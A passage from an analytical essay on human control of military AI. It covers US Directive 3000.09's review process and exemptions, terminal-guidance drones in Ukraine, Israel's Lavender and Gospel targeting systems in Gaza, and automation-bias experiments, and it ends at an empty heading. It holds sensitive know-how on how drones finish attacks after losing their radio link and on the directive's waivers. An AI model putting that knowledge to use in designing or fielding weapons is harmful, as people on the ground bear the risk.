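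For all three experiments, the Air Force published error rates for people and for machines, but not for people working with the machines, which would be the most useful figure. A team could do better than either if officers catch the software's mistakes, or worse than the software alone if they replace good plans with bad ones. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that officers were correcting the plans but doesn't show how well. The series continued in 2026 with a larger event in May, after which Ohlund again reported faster decisions, though the analysis was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*).

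### Whether a machine can be a teammate

The Air Force Research Laboratory asked the US National Academies what makes human-machine teams work. The committee's report, *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), found that adding AI does not reliably improve a team. People need to understand what the software is doing, predict what it will do next and recognise when it is outside the conditions it was built for. If they can't, its errors can make them perform worse than they would alone. The committee also expected AI to need human oversight for the foreseeable future because it handled new situations poorly. AI has improved greatly since then, so that reason is now weaker. But officers still have trouble understanding the software, and may have more as its reasoning gets harder to follow.

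The committee defended the word "team" as a useful way to think about design, but insisted that people should be in charge. Designers who picture a team are more likely to ask what the operator needs to learn from the machine and when. Participants in DASH went further, speaking of "digital teammates" and "machine teammates".

Critics think this language is misleading. In *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007), Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that people expect of teammates. Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson objected in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023) that collaboration implies partners of similar standing, who can bear comparable responsibility. Software can't bear responsibility. A commander can question or discipline a lieutenant over a bad recommendation, or send them for trial, and lieutenants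 know this when they give advice.

The dispute over calling machines "teammates" matters because the name can affect how operators treat them. People give teammates the benefit of the doubt, as the air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes did when he passed on a false report unchecked. An operator who trusts a program in the same way may skip the check that justifies having an operator.

Operators can also trust AI too little. The War Zone recounts a DARPA test in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, convinced that it would endanger him. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that making operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort is a poor goal if the software is sometimes wrong. An officer should readily accept its fuel calculations if these have always been right, but hesitate over its choice of an infrared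 weapon on a cloudy day. To do that, the officer needs a record of where the software fails.

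## The 2023 directive and how a weapon passes through it

An officer can know where a weapon's software fails only if somebody has tested it and passed on the results. Directive 3000.09 requires both for American weapons. The Department of Defense issued the current text on 25 January 2023. The department has to reissue, update or cancel each directive within ten years, and the previous version dated from 2012. Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, called the result "not a major policy change" in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. The 2023 version adds a procedure for developers to request the senior approval that some weapons already needed under the 2012 version.

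### What the directive covers

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use, whether or not they are lethal. It leaves out:

- cyber capabilities
- platforms that carry no weapons, such as surveillance drones
- unguided munitions, and those an operator steers by hand with a laser or wire
- mines and unexploded ordnance
- systems that are not weapons.

Some of these exclusions are easy to justify. No software chooses where an unguided bomb lands, for example. The exclusion of mines is odder, because a mine goes off without anyone choosing the particular victim. A drone that sat by a road and attacked passing trucks would do much the same job as a mine, but would probably count as an autonomous weapon.

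The 2012 list did not include the exclusion of systems that are not weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) also points out that the directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

### What designers must build in

Every weapon the directive covers, including those that don't need senior approval, must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. The first of the more concrete requirements is that a weapon must stay within the time and area its commander and operator intended, or else stop or request more input.

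In *NOTEWORTHY*, his clause-by-clause notes on the directive, Scharre (2023) concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that operate without limits on time and geography. But the directive doesn't give figures for those limits. If a commander intends a drone to search 500 square kilometres for nine hours, it complies by staying within that area and time.

The directive also requires that trained operators be able to readily understand the weapon's screen and controls, for instance through a display that shows which actions the operator must take and which the weapon will take. The weapon must give transparent feedback on its status, and operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The officer who told Patriot batteries to bring their launchers to ready in 2003 lacked this kind of information. A display that met the 2023 standard should have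 shown him that the batteries were in automatic mode and that the weapon would take the next step itself.

None of this guarantees that an operator can recall a weapon. A fire-and-forget missile, which nobody can stop after launch, can still comply. The requirements are arguably stricter for weapons that use AI, because the directive incorporates ethical principles that the department adopted in 2020. One of them calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. This principle would apply to a radar-hunting drone with machine-learned recognition but not to a similar drone that runs on ordinary software, even if both were equally dangerous to people on the ground.

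### Testing, and how much confidence is enough

Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must look for unplanned behaviour and check that the weapon can survive cyber attacks. If it uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Later changes to the weapon require more testing, and its owners must watch for changes in its surroundings that also require it. These rules apply however the department buys the weapon, and they cover semi-autonomous missiles as well as autonomous ones.

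The results must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected. The 2012 text said "ensure", and Human Rights Watch objects to the weaker phrase, which it counts six times in the new version. The weaker phrase is more accurate, because no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon never fails. If a gun faces a friendly drone in 300 independent trials and holds its fire every time, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it would fire at friendly drones less than 1 per cent of the time. At a busy base that flies 2,000 friendly drone sorties in a year, a rate just under 1 per cent would still mean almost 20 wrong shots. The estimate also assumes that the trials resembled real operations.

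A better objection is that the directive does not specify how much confidence is enough. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission, and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging.

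### Two rounds of senior approval

Unless an exemption applies, three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Two of the officials take part both times.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
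| Human judgment | The design allows it in the planned use | The weapon, its controls and the training demonstrably allow it |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises them | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor for changes that could cause new failures |
| Testing | Plans exist | Results exist, and show that engineers can correct the software quickly |
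| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B for the largest programmes, and after the preliminary design review for others. Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover the science and technology work before formal development, according to Breaking Defense. A team can therefore build and try out an experimental weapon without senior approval. But if a commander takes the prototype into a real operation, the directive treats it as fielded.

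Four kinds of use are exempt from both rounds:

- A semi-autonomous weapon may use any kind of force, provided it has no mode in which it is intended to act autonomously.
- An operator-supervised weapon may defend a staffed base, or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle, against attacks that are very fast or very large. It may select only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people.
- An operator-supervised weapon may defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again selecting only materiel.
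- An autonomous weapon may use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

Exempt weapons still go through testing, legal review and the ordinary purchasing process. Developers should also record why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre describes this as a box to check, and notes that the purchasing process previously had no such box.

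A flow chart presents the exemptions as yes-or-no questions, and a weapon that gets a "yes" to any of them goes through the ordinary process. Developers who are unsure can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, whose members come from the department's policy, research, purchasing, testing, legal and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. The group has no vote. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that its job was to "put the paper package together" for the officials who decide. A service or agency must ask before the group advises on whether a weapon needs senior review, so the organisation that wants the weapon first judges whether it is exempt.

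The flow chart omits the waiver. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and the directive sets no time limit on the waiver. Any one of the reviewing officials can request it, whereas the 2012 wording named them jointly.

In 2012 the Department of Defense also stated that a waiver could not remove the legal review, but the 2023 text omits this statement. The omission probably matters less than it seems to, because the waiver covers only the section on senior review and the paragraph that requires it, and a separate paragraph obliges the services to carry out legal reviews. The waiver does not cover the testing rules either, so a service in a hurry can skip the senior signatures but must still test the weapon.

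### Five weapons put through the procedure

| Weapon | Senior review? | Deciding paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised gun defending a base against drones | No | 1.2.d(2) |
| The same gun selecting people | Yes | 1.2.c |
| Loitering munition whose operator picks the target | No | 1.2.d(1) |
| That munition with an added mode that searches and chooses | Yes | 1.2.c(1) |
| Software that only recommends targets | No, it is outside the directive | 1.1.b(7) |

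The base's gun tracks incoming drones and shoots them down unless its operator intervenes. A swarm of explosive drones fits the exemption for defence against fast or large attacks. A single slow drone taking photographs is harder to classify, because it may not be attacking and the operator may have several minutes to decide. The base could avoid the question by using automatic mode only against attacks.

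As Scharre reads it, the 2012 exemption required people to be near the gun, where they could shut it down by hand, while the 2023 text lets operators supervise it from another site through "networked defense." An operator-supervised weapon must by definition allow operators to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even when the weapon malfunctions. That requirement casts doubt on Breaking Defense's conclusion that such a gun could go on firing if the network failed and nobody was on site, since its only supervisor would have no way to stop it. Still, the directive contains no explicit rule on what the gun should do when the link drops.

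Patriot's automatic mode would qualify for the same exemption, so the senior review does not normally cover the kind of weapon that destroyed two friendly aircraft in 2003. Exemption does not make approval quick, either. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued a memo intended to reform the lengthy process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

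If the army mounts the gun on an uncrewed supply truck, the gun falls under the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which does not mention fast or large attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work" there. He imagined an armed supply robot that happens to wander near enemy tanks and fights them without senior approval.

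The gun at the base needs both rounds of approval before it may select people by itself, such as attackers running at the fence. The local commander cannot allow this by changing a setting, because the directive makes the regional commands responsible for keeping weapons within their exemptions. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but the directive does not contain one, so approval is possible. The distinction between people and materiel is also unclear, since a truck speeding towards the gate is materiel but has a driver.

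Whether the gun is exempt is less clear if an operator selects each attacker and the gun only aims and fires. That use is semi-autonomous, but the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no autonomous mode, and this gun has one for drones. Under a strict reading, the gun as a whole fits neither exemption. A sensible official would probably treat the two uses separately and exempt both.

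The third case is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it. It sends video to an operator, who marks one vehicle. The drone may pursue that vehicle even after losing its radio link, because the operator has already chosen it. The operator could not just mark "tanks", since under the 2023 text a general class or type of target is not a "specific target group". Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the directive.

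The case is harder if the vehicle drives under a bridge and two similar ones come out. In 2023 the Department of Defense dropped its express rule against picking new targets when the radio link fails. The directive's definitions still lead to much the same result, because a drone that chooses between the two vehicles has selected a target for itself. But an engineer is more likely to overlook a restriction that must be inferred from a glossary than one stated plainly as a design rule.

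Now suppose a software update from the manufacturer lets the drone search an area ten kilometres by ten and attack any armoured vehicle it recognises. The airframe and warhead are the same, but the weapon loses its exemption and needs both approvals, even if most crews still pick targets by hand. The directive expressly includes existing weapons that become autonomous when modified.

The word "intended" is open to interpretation. A drone may be capable of searching for and choosing targets while its owner intends to use it only with an operator's consent, as Anduril's chief executive described the Altius. Just Security treats such a drone as semi-autonomous in practice. The flow chart supports this reading, because one of its questions is whether a weapon is "only intended" for semi-autonomous use. But if the search mode is already installed, a unit under pressure might be able to turn it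 on in minutes, and only an order would prevent this.

Even after officials approved the new mode, the drone would need another senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures came to differ substantially from what they had approved. A move from open desert to a city would probably require a new review. Whether retraining the recognition software on last week's images would require one is harder to decide. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that even small changes to the training data can significantly shift a model's behaviour, and that testing one version can take longer than developing the next.

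Targeting software that only recommends targets is not a weapon, so the directive's rules on design, testing and screens do not apply to it, though the department's general AI principles still do. However, the directive lists cueing potential targets to operators among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, so it would cover a program built into a drone's control station but not the same program on a headquarters server. If the headquarters software sent its choices straight to armed drones, the combined system would select and engage targets and should count as an autonomous weapon. Having one person approve each choice, even in two seconds, may be enough to keep the software outside the directive.

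### What changed from 2012

Horowitz's description of the 2023 directive as a minor update is mostly fair. It keeps the definition of an autonomous weapon, the human-judgment standard and the two rounds of approval, and it still bans no weapon. Some changes tighten control, such as the limits on area, the check on risks to non-targets and the new review for substantially altered weapons. Others loosen it, including remote supervision of base defences and the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

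Human Rights Watch was troubled by two further changes of wording, one of which was the removal of the phrase "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". A Pentagon official explained that the word "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". The deletion fits a long American campaign against the word, but it removes little protection because the directive now refers to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system".

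The other change is to the definition of an unintended engagement, which used to mean force "resulting in damage" to unintended targets and now means force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared that the new definition would exclude civilian harm from an attack on the intended target. But it also includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage, which answers much of that concern.

### What the department has to disclose

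In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that the department had not yet had to put any weapon through senior review, according to Breaking Defense. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or any such weapon had received a waiver. Officials have since said less. One declined to comment on individual weapons at a briefing for campaigners in January 2023, and nearly two years later DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) described officials as still "tight-lipped".

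Congress responded with *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a section of the defence act for fiscal 2025. It requires the secretary of defense to send the defence committees a list each year, until the end of 2029, of the lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, rejected or granted a waiver, or are still reviewing. The first report was due by 31 December 2025. Each report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, and the law does not require the department to publish it.

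A year later, Congress's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* added legal reviews to these reports and required the department to tell the committees about any waiver within 30 days. Under *10 USC 130g* (2025), the notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver is expected to last.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that these rules do not require the department to tell Congress when a waiver runs past its expected end. Later annual reports may omit it too, because they cover only the period since the last one. They suggest requiring updates on extended and open-ended waivers. A larger gap is that exempt weapons need not appear on any of the lists, so the committees could receive a complete report that names no automatic air defences.

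The public has learned little from any of this. In March 2026, three months after the first report was due, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had such weapons or was developing them.

### Objections to the review and the case for it

Critics have good reason to complain about secrecy. The officials who approve a weapon work for the department that wants it, and every member of the working group is a government employee or a serving member of the armed forces. The executive can also change the procedure, and in June 2026 the White House ordered the department to review and update the directive. Test reports are properly kept secret because an enemy could use them to learn how to fool the weapon, but that danger doesn't justify withholding the number of weapons the department has approved, rejected and waived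 through.

Defenders see the directive as a way to get useful weapons into service with better evidence that they work. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, writes that some leaders had treated the old version as a barrier, although it only added scrutiny. The new version specifies which tests a programme manager must plan, where to send the application and whose signatures to get. It also entitles testers to be involved in programmes that use faster purchasing routes, and identifies officials who can be held responsible for a bad approval.

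Some arms-control advocates agree that the procedure makes autonomous weapons easier to develop. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that it was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light". Mary Wareham, who helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, criticised it for the same reason. They disagree with the directive's defenders more about whether the United States should have more of these weapons than about what the directive does. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim that it blocks nothing useful, partly because a manager who expects a difficult review may never propose the weapon.

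The speed of the review is a more practical problem. Wood and Hamilton argue against cutting the review and propose running it alongside development, with military lawyers and operational advisers working inside arms companies. A defect found at the end forces engineers to redo every version built on top of it, so early advice could save time and lives. The directive already requires one round of approval before formal development, which helps a little. The advisers would have to stay out of the final decision because they would otherwise be judging their own work.

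The review does less to protect operators from overload. It requires suitable training and controls, and evidence that people can exercise judgment with them, but like the 2012 text, it does not specify how many weapons one person may supervise. Suppose testers try the base gun with one operator. An alert arrives every 40 seconds and takes 10 seconds to check, so the operator is busy a quarter of the time. If the base then puts the same person in charge of six such guns, the alerts require 60 seconds of attention every 40 seconds, and at least a third of them must go unchecked.

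A change in staffing does not trigger a new senior review, and this gun was already exempt from review. But the directive tells the regional commands to use weapons in ways consistent with their testing, operator training and tactics. If the gun's procedures require one operator for each gun, the base has broken the rules. If they don't specify how many operators are needed, the base commander can argue that nothing about the weapon has changed.

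## Operators in Ukraine and Gaza, 2022 to 2026

Directive 3000.09 does not bind Ukraine, Russia or Israel, and in their recent wars the human role shrank in two ways. In Ukraine, jamming cut the radio link between pilots and their drones, so engineers gave the drones software that could finish an attack alone. In Gaza, Israeli personnel kept command of the weapons, but software proposed many of the people and buildings they attacked.

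### How a drone finishes an attack by itself

The typical strike drone in Ukraine is a small first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. According to CSIS, it takes three to six people to hit one target with one of these drones, including the pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming readings, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides on the attack.

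A drone pilot's work can be wasted if the radio link fails. CSIS's March 2025 study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes portable Russian jammers that block signals within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable target, so the link often fails in the last seconds, when the pilot most needs it. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones. Frontline operators told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time.

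Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers the drone through this last stretch. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, an attack goes roughly like this:

1. The pilot enters a PIN code before the mission, so that nobody who captures the drone can use its targeting function.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area by video and watches the strength of the signal.
3. If jamming begins on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone comes out on the other side.
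4. The pilot finds a target, confirms it by eye and locks the software on to it.
5. The software takes over the steering. While the link lasts, the pilot can still nudge the drone, for example towards a tank's thinnest armour.
6. If the link fails, the software holds the target in view and flies the drone into it.

A module from another company, The Fourth Law, costs about $50 to $100. One algorithm follows the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves.

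Once the radio link is lost, the pilot cannot see what the drone is about to hit, switch to another target or call off the attack, even if a family car pulls up beside the targeted truck or the truck's crew climb out with their hands up. CSIS reports that Ukrainian operators can override the autonomous functions, but an override has to travel over the same link.

This loss of control is usually short. A drone flying at 100 km an hour crosses 300 metres of jamming in about 11 seconds. But it can last longer as the software improves, because the pilot can hand over control earlier. CSIS reports that drones can now recognise targets from about 1 km away in combat and 2 km in the best conditions, distances they would cover in 36 and 72 seconds at the same speed. A Harpy, by comparison, can search for nine hours. A gun crew firing at map coordinates can't recall a shell either, and it has a weaker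 basis for its attack than a pilot who looked at a particular vehicle half a minute earlier.

### How much the software helps

According to CSIS, terminal guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A unit may then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that the hit rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent in one brigade that used his products.

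These figures come from people who use or sell the software, and other users are less impressed. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and worked badly against vehicles driving over uneven ground. Highly skilled pilots also have less to gain, because they already succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time. I think the improvement is real, since jamming explains so many of the misses, but that it is smaller for units with skilled pilots and moving targets. A hit only means that the drone reached whatever the pilot had marked, even if that was the wrong truck.

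Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, which helps an army short of people. The software replaces flying skill, but a new pilot still has to recognise targets and tell an army truck from a civilian one, often on poor analogue video.

Pilots also rely on information that other people gather. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield-management software, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. If someone mislabels a farm building as a command post, a pilot many kilometres away may have no way to notice.

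Pilots of the Lyutyi, a long-range drone, depend on others even more. One told CSIS that analysts he doesn't know write his plan, which runs 15 to 20 pages and describes the target and the mission minute by minute. He then guides the drone by hand to a target more than 1,250 km away, often without video. He has far more control over the drone than an FPV pilot who has lost the link, but other people have made nearly all the judgments about the target.

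### Spiderweb and the V2U

In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups by hand on their screens. Each drone could then correct its course without a signal, use its camera to identify and prioritise targets, and explode on impact. If an operator marks a row of bombers and the software picks one, the software has chosen a target, but only from a group that a person selected. The US directive would treat such a weapon as semi-autonomous.

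This division of work was fairly safe because the targets were parked bombers. They do not drive away or mix with civilian traffic, so the operator's decision was unlikely to go out of date before impact. The same software would need much closer supervision over a road used by both army and civilian trucks.

Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition, in February 2025. It can reportedly use AI to find, choose and attack targets without a radio link to an operator. If so, it meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon. Its task is harder than the Harpy's, because similar-looking vehicles are harder to tell apart on camera than radar signals are.

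The public evidence on the V2U is thin. The description comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia but whose forces are also best placed to observe the drone. CSIS wrote in 2026 that nobody had fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia had come closest, but later in the same paper said Russia was already fielding "fully autonomous systems". The confusion may come partly from the definition, because CSIS expects a truly autonomous drone to take a goal and work out its own route, target and method of attack. A V2U could fall short of that and still select and engage a target by itself. Neither CSIS nor Just Security reports how often it has done so, or how often it chose wrongly.

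| Function | Status in Ukraine | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Steering to a target that a pilot has marked | In regular use | Pilots, manufacturers and CSIS |
| Recognising possible targets on video | Routine by mid-2026, as an aid to the pilot | CSIS |
| Attacking a position without infantry | Done near Lyptsi in December 2024, with people steering the robots remotely | CSIS |
| Coordinating drones as a true swarm | Small experiments by early 2025 | CSIS |
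| Choosing and attacking a target with no operator | Reported for Russia's V2U | Ukrainian intelligence |

Other observers described a similar limit. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying the target. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard described the existing technology as "task-level autonomy". A colleague said that both sides already had the means for greater autonomy but did not use them widely, and expected wider use within 18 months.

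### Names and buildings in Gaza

In Gaza, the Israeli military was short of approved targets. According to a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, analysts before the war had to confirm each entry in the military's target bank with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while the new software produced 100 a day.

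On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel. According to Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, the Israeli army said that by 10 November it had attacked 15,000 targets, which works out to more than 400 a day.

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), one of two programs that helped to supply targets, mainly proposes buildings and other structures. It uses hundreds of algorithms to search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks. They might, for example, find small changes in a field over several years that suggest someone has buried a rocket launcher there. An analyst vets each proposal before a senior officer adds it to the target bank.

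The Israeli military's Lavender software proposes people as targets. Abraham (2024) described it in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Staff gave the software data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which characteristics they shared. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses could raise the score.

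The computer scientist Rainer Rehak, in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The software starts with some confirmed militants, but no confirmed civilians, and measures how closely everyone else resembles the militants. This helps explain why, according to Abraham's sources, Lavender sometimes mistakenly marked police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives, whose communication patterns resembled those of militants, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone.

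The military set a threshold, and everyone Lavender scored above it became a potential target. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people. According to Abraham, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war and found that roughly 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The military then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean about 3,700 mistakes at the list's peak.

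The real error rate may have been higher because the score threshold changed. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". People with lower scores resemble known militants less closely, so more of them are likely to be misidentified. If the error rate were 10 per cent among the 10,000 highest-scoring people and 30 per cent among the next 10,000, lowering the threshold to include both groups would double the overall rate to 20 per cent. Anyone relying on a sample taken before the change would still believe it was 10 per cent.

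### Approval in 20 seconds

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked. He did dozens of these checks a day and confirmed only that the target was male, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. A separate examination of likely civilian deaths followed. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

His check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not the error he considered most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

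Unlike the Patriot crew in Kuwait, who thought a missile was coming, these officers had no need to check a person's identity so quickly. At B.'s pace, sixty checks would have taken 20 minutes. The army had reason to hurry once software called "Where's Daddy?" reported that a marked man had come home, since he might leave again, but officers could have investigated who he was long before that. B. said the pressure came from superiors who shouted for more targets.

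The Washington Post's sources gave a more varied account. Vetting a proposal from Lavender or the Gospel took between three minutes and five hours. At the start of the war, the number of pieces of human intelligence required to support a Lavender match fell from two to one, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration. Another source agreed that at certain times staff checked only that the target was male. The 20-second figure should therefore be read as one officer's practice with junior suspects early in the war, not as a standard for the whole military.

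Senior commanders may not have been able to make up for a weak check. A former senior official told the Post that the reports they received did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or human sources. Abraham's sources also said that the army set in advance how many civilians it would accept killing alongside each junior militant, and that this number was 15 or 20 in the early weeks. A fixed allowance removes much of the judgment that proportionality requires.

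Some of the officers defended Lavender. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That argument has some force, because grief and anger can distort a careful review too, but it would be fairer to compare Lavender alone with Lavender followed by a proper investigation. Another officer thought such an investigation was not worth the time for a junior militant. That defence is more candid, but it is harder to reconcile with the duty to verify targets.

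### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject most of these claims. In April 2024 the IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the military did not use AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist.

In a fuller account, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes three human steps. A trained analyst independently examines the evidence and decides whether the person or object is a lawful target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve that finding. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, and staff assess the expected civilian harm of each attack individually. Neither program may be the only basis for identifying a target.

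This account and the officers' testimony are partly compatible, because an analyst can examine a target as the rule requires without spending long on it or opening the underlying intelligence. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compared the two accounts and noted that the military did not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The Israeli military denies that Lavender predicts who is a militant, contradicting Abraham's reporting. The denial is hard to believe because Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military data-science centre described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The officer said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and stressed that people made the final decisions.

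Later testimony has not settled the dispute. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, describe a documentary for which they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, mostly intelligence officers. Abraham had already used some of the interviews in his articles, so the evidence is only partly new. The IDF replied that nobody could verify who the anonymous witnesses were. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that in October the IDF specifically denied letting AI select targets. Anonymity weakens the testimony, but Israeli soldiers can face prosecution for describing military technology without permission, and the Washington Post heard similar accounts in its own interviews.

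One officer in the film said he had cleared hundreds of strikes knowing that families were at home. He explained that "the objective is to destroy". Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders already wanted destruction on a huge scale, and that AI supplied enough targets to carry it out while making each strike look like a separate lawful decision. If that is right, longer reviews would have spared some people whom Lavender had misidentified, but would have done little to protect the families of those it had identified correctly.

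Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and Israeli military officials have reportedly accepted a figure of about 70,000. Neither total shows how many people died in strikes that software had proposed.

### What "human in the loop" leaves out

An FPV pilot in Ukraine and an intelligence officer in Gaza can both count as a human in the loop, because a person selects or approves the target before the weapon strikes. But they decide at different points. The pilot chooses a vehicle by sight and lets the machine finish the attack. The officer receives a name that the machine has already selected, and people then carry out the attack.

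Operator oversight fails in different ways in Ukraine and Gaza. A Ukrainian pilot may make a sound decision that is wrong 30 seconds later, and a better radio link would help. In Gaza, an officer who had never seen the evidence could make a decision that was wrong from the start, even with a perfect link to the aircraft. That officer needed more time, access to the intelligence and superiors who would accept a refusal.

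A record that a human approved the target would look the same whether a pilot had watched a tank for half a minute or an officer had listened for a male voice. The US directive would not separate good judgment from bad here either, because it would cover the drone but not Lavender, which is a decision-support system.

Some Ukrainian drones now use software both to propose targets and to complete attacks. ZIR, a kit about the size of a bar of soap, can detect infantry, tanks, trucks and civilian cars by itself and lock on to them from 1 km away. If it suggests a target just before the link fails, the pilot has only a few seconds to decide whether to accept. If the pilot accepts, the software completes the attack.

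## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

After a strike in Ukraine or Gaza, outsiders can rarely tell which of the software's proposals were wrong, so they can't work out how many mistakes the operators caught. Experimenters can measure this because they plant the mistakes themselves. They have found that some people show "automation bias" and follow advice that their own instruments contradict, while others ignore advice that is right.

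### Students in a simulated cockpit

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias in simulated flight. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button when either showed an event that required a response. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did.

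Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, about 89 compared with 84 for the others. Removing the aid would have prevented these mistakes but caused more ordinary ones.

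Skitka then tried some remedies on 144 students. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member. Telling students that they must check the aid did not help significantly. But when trainers explained automation bias and the errors it causes, students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The explanation did not help students notice events the aid had missed. The second crew member had 75 multiplication problems to do at the same time, so that result is weak evidence against having a second reviewer.

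### Friend or enemy

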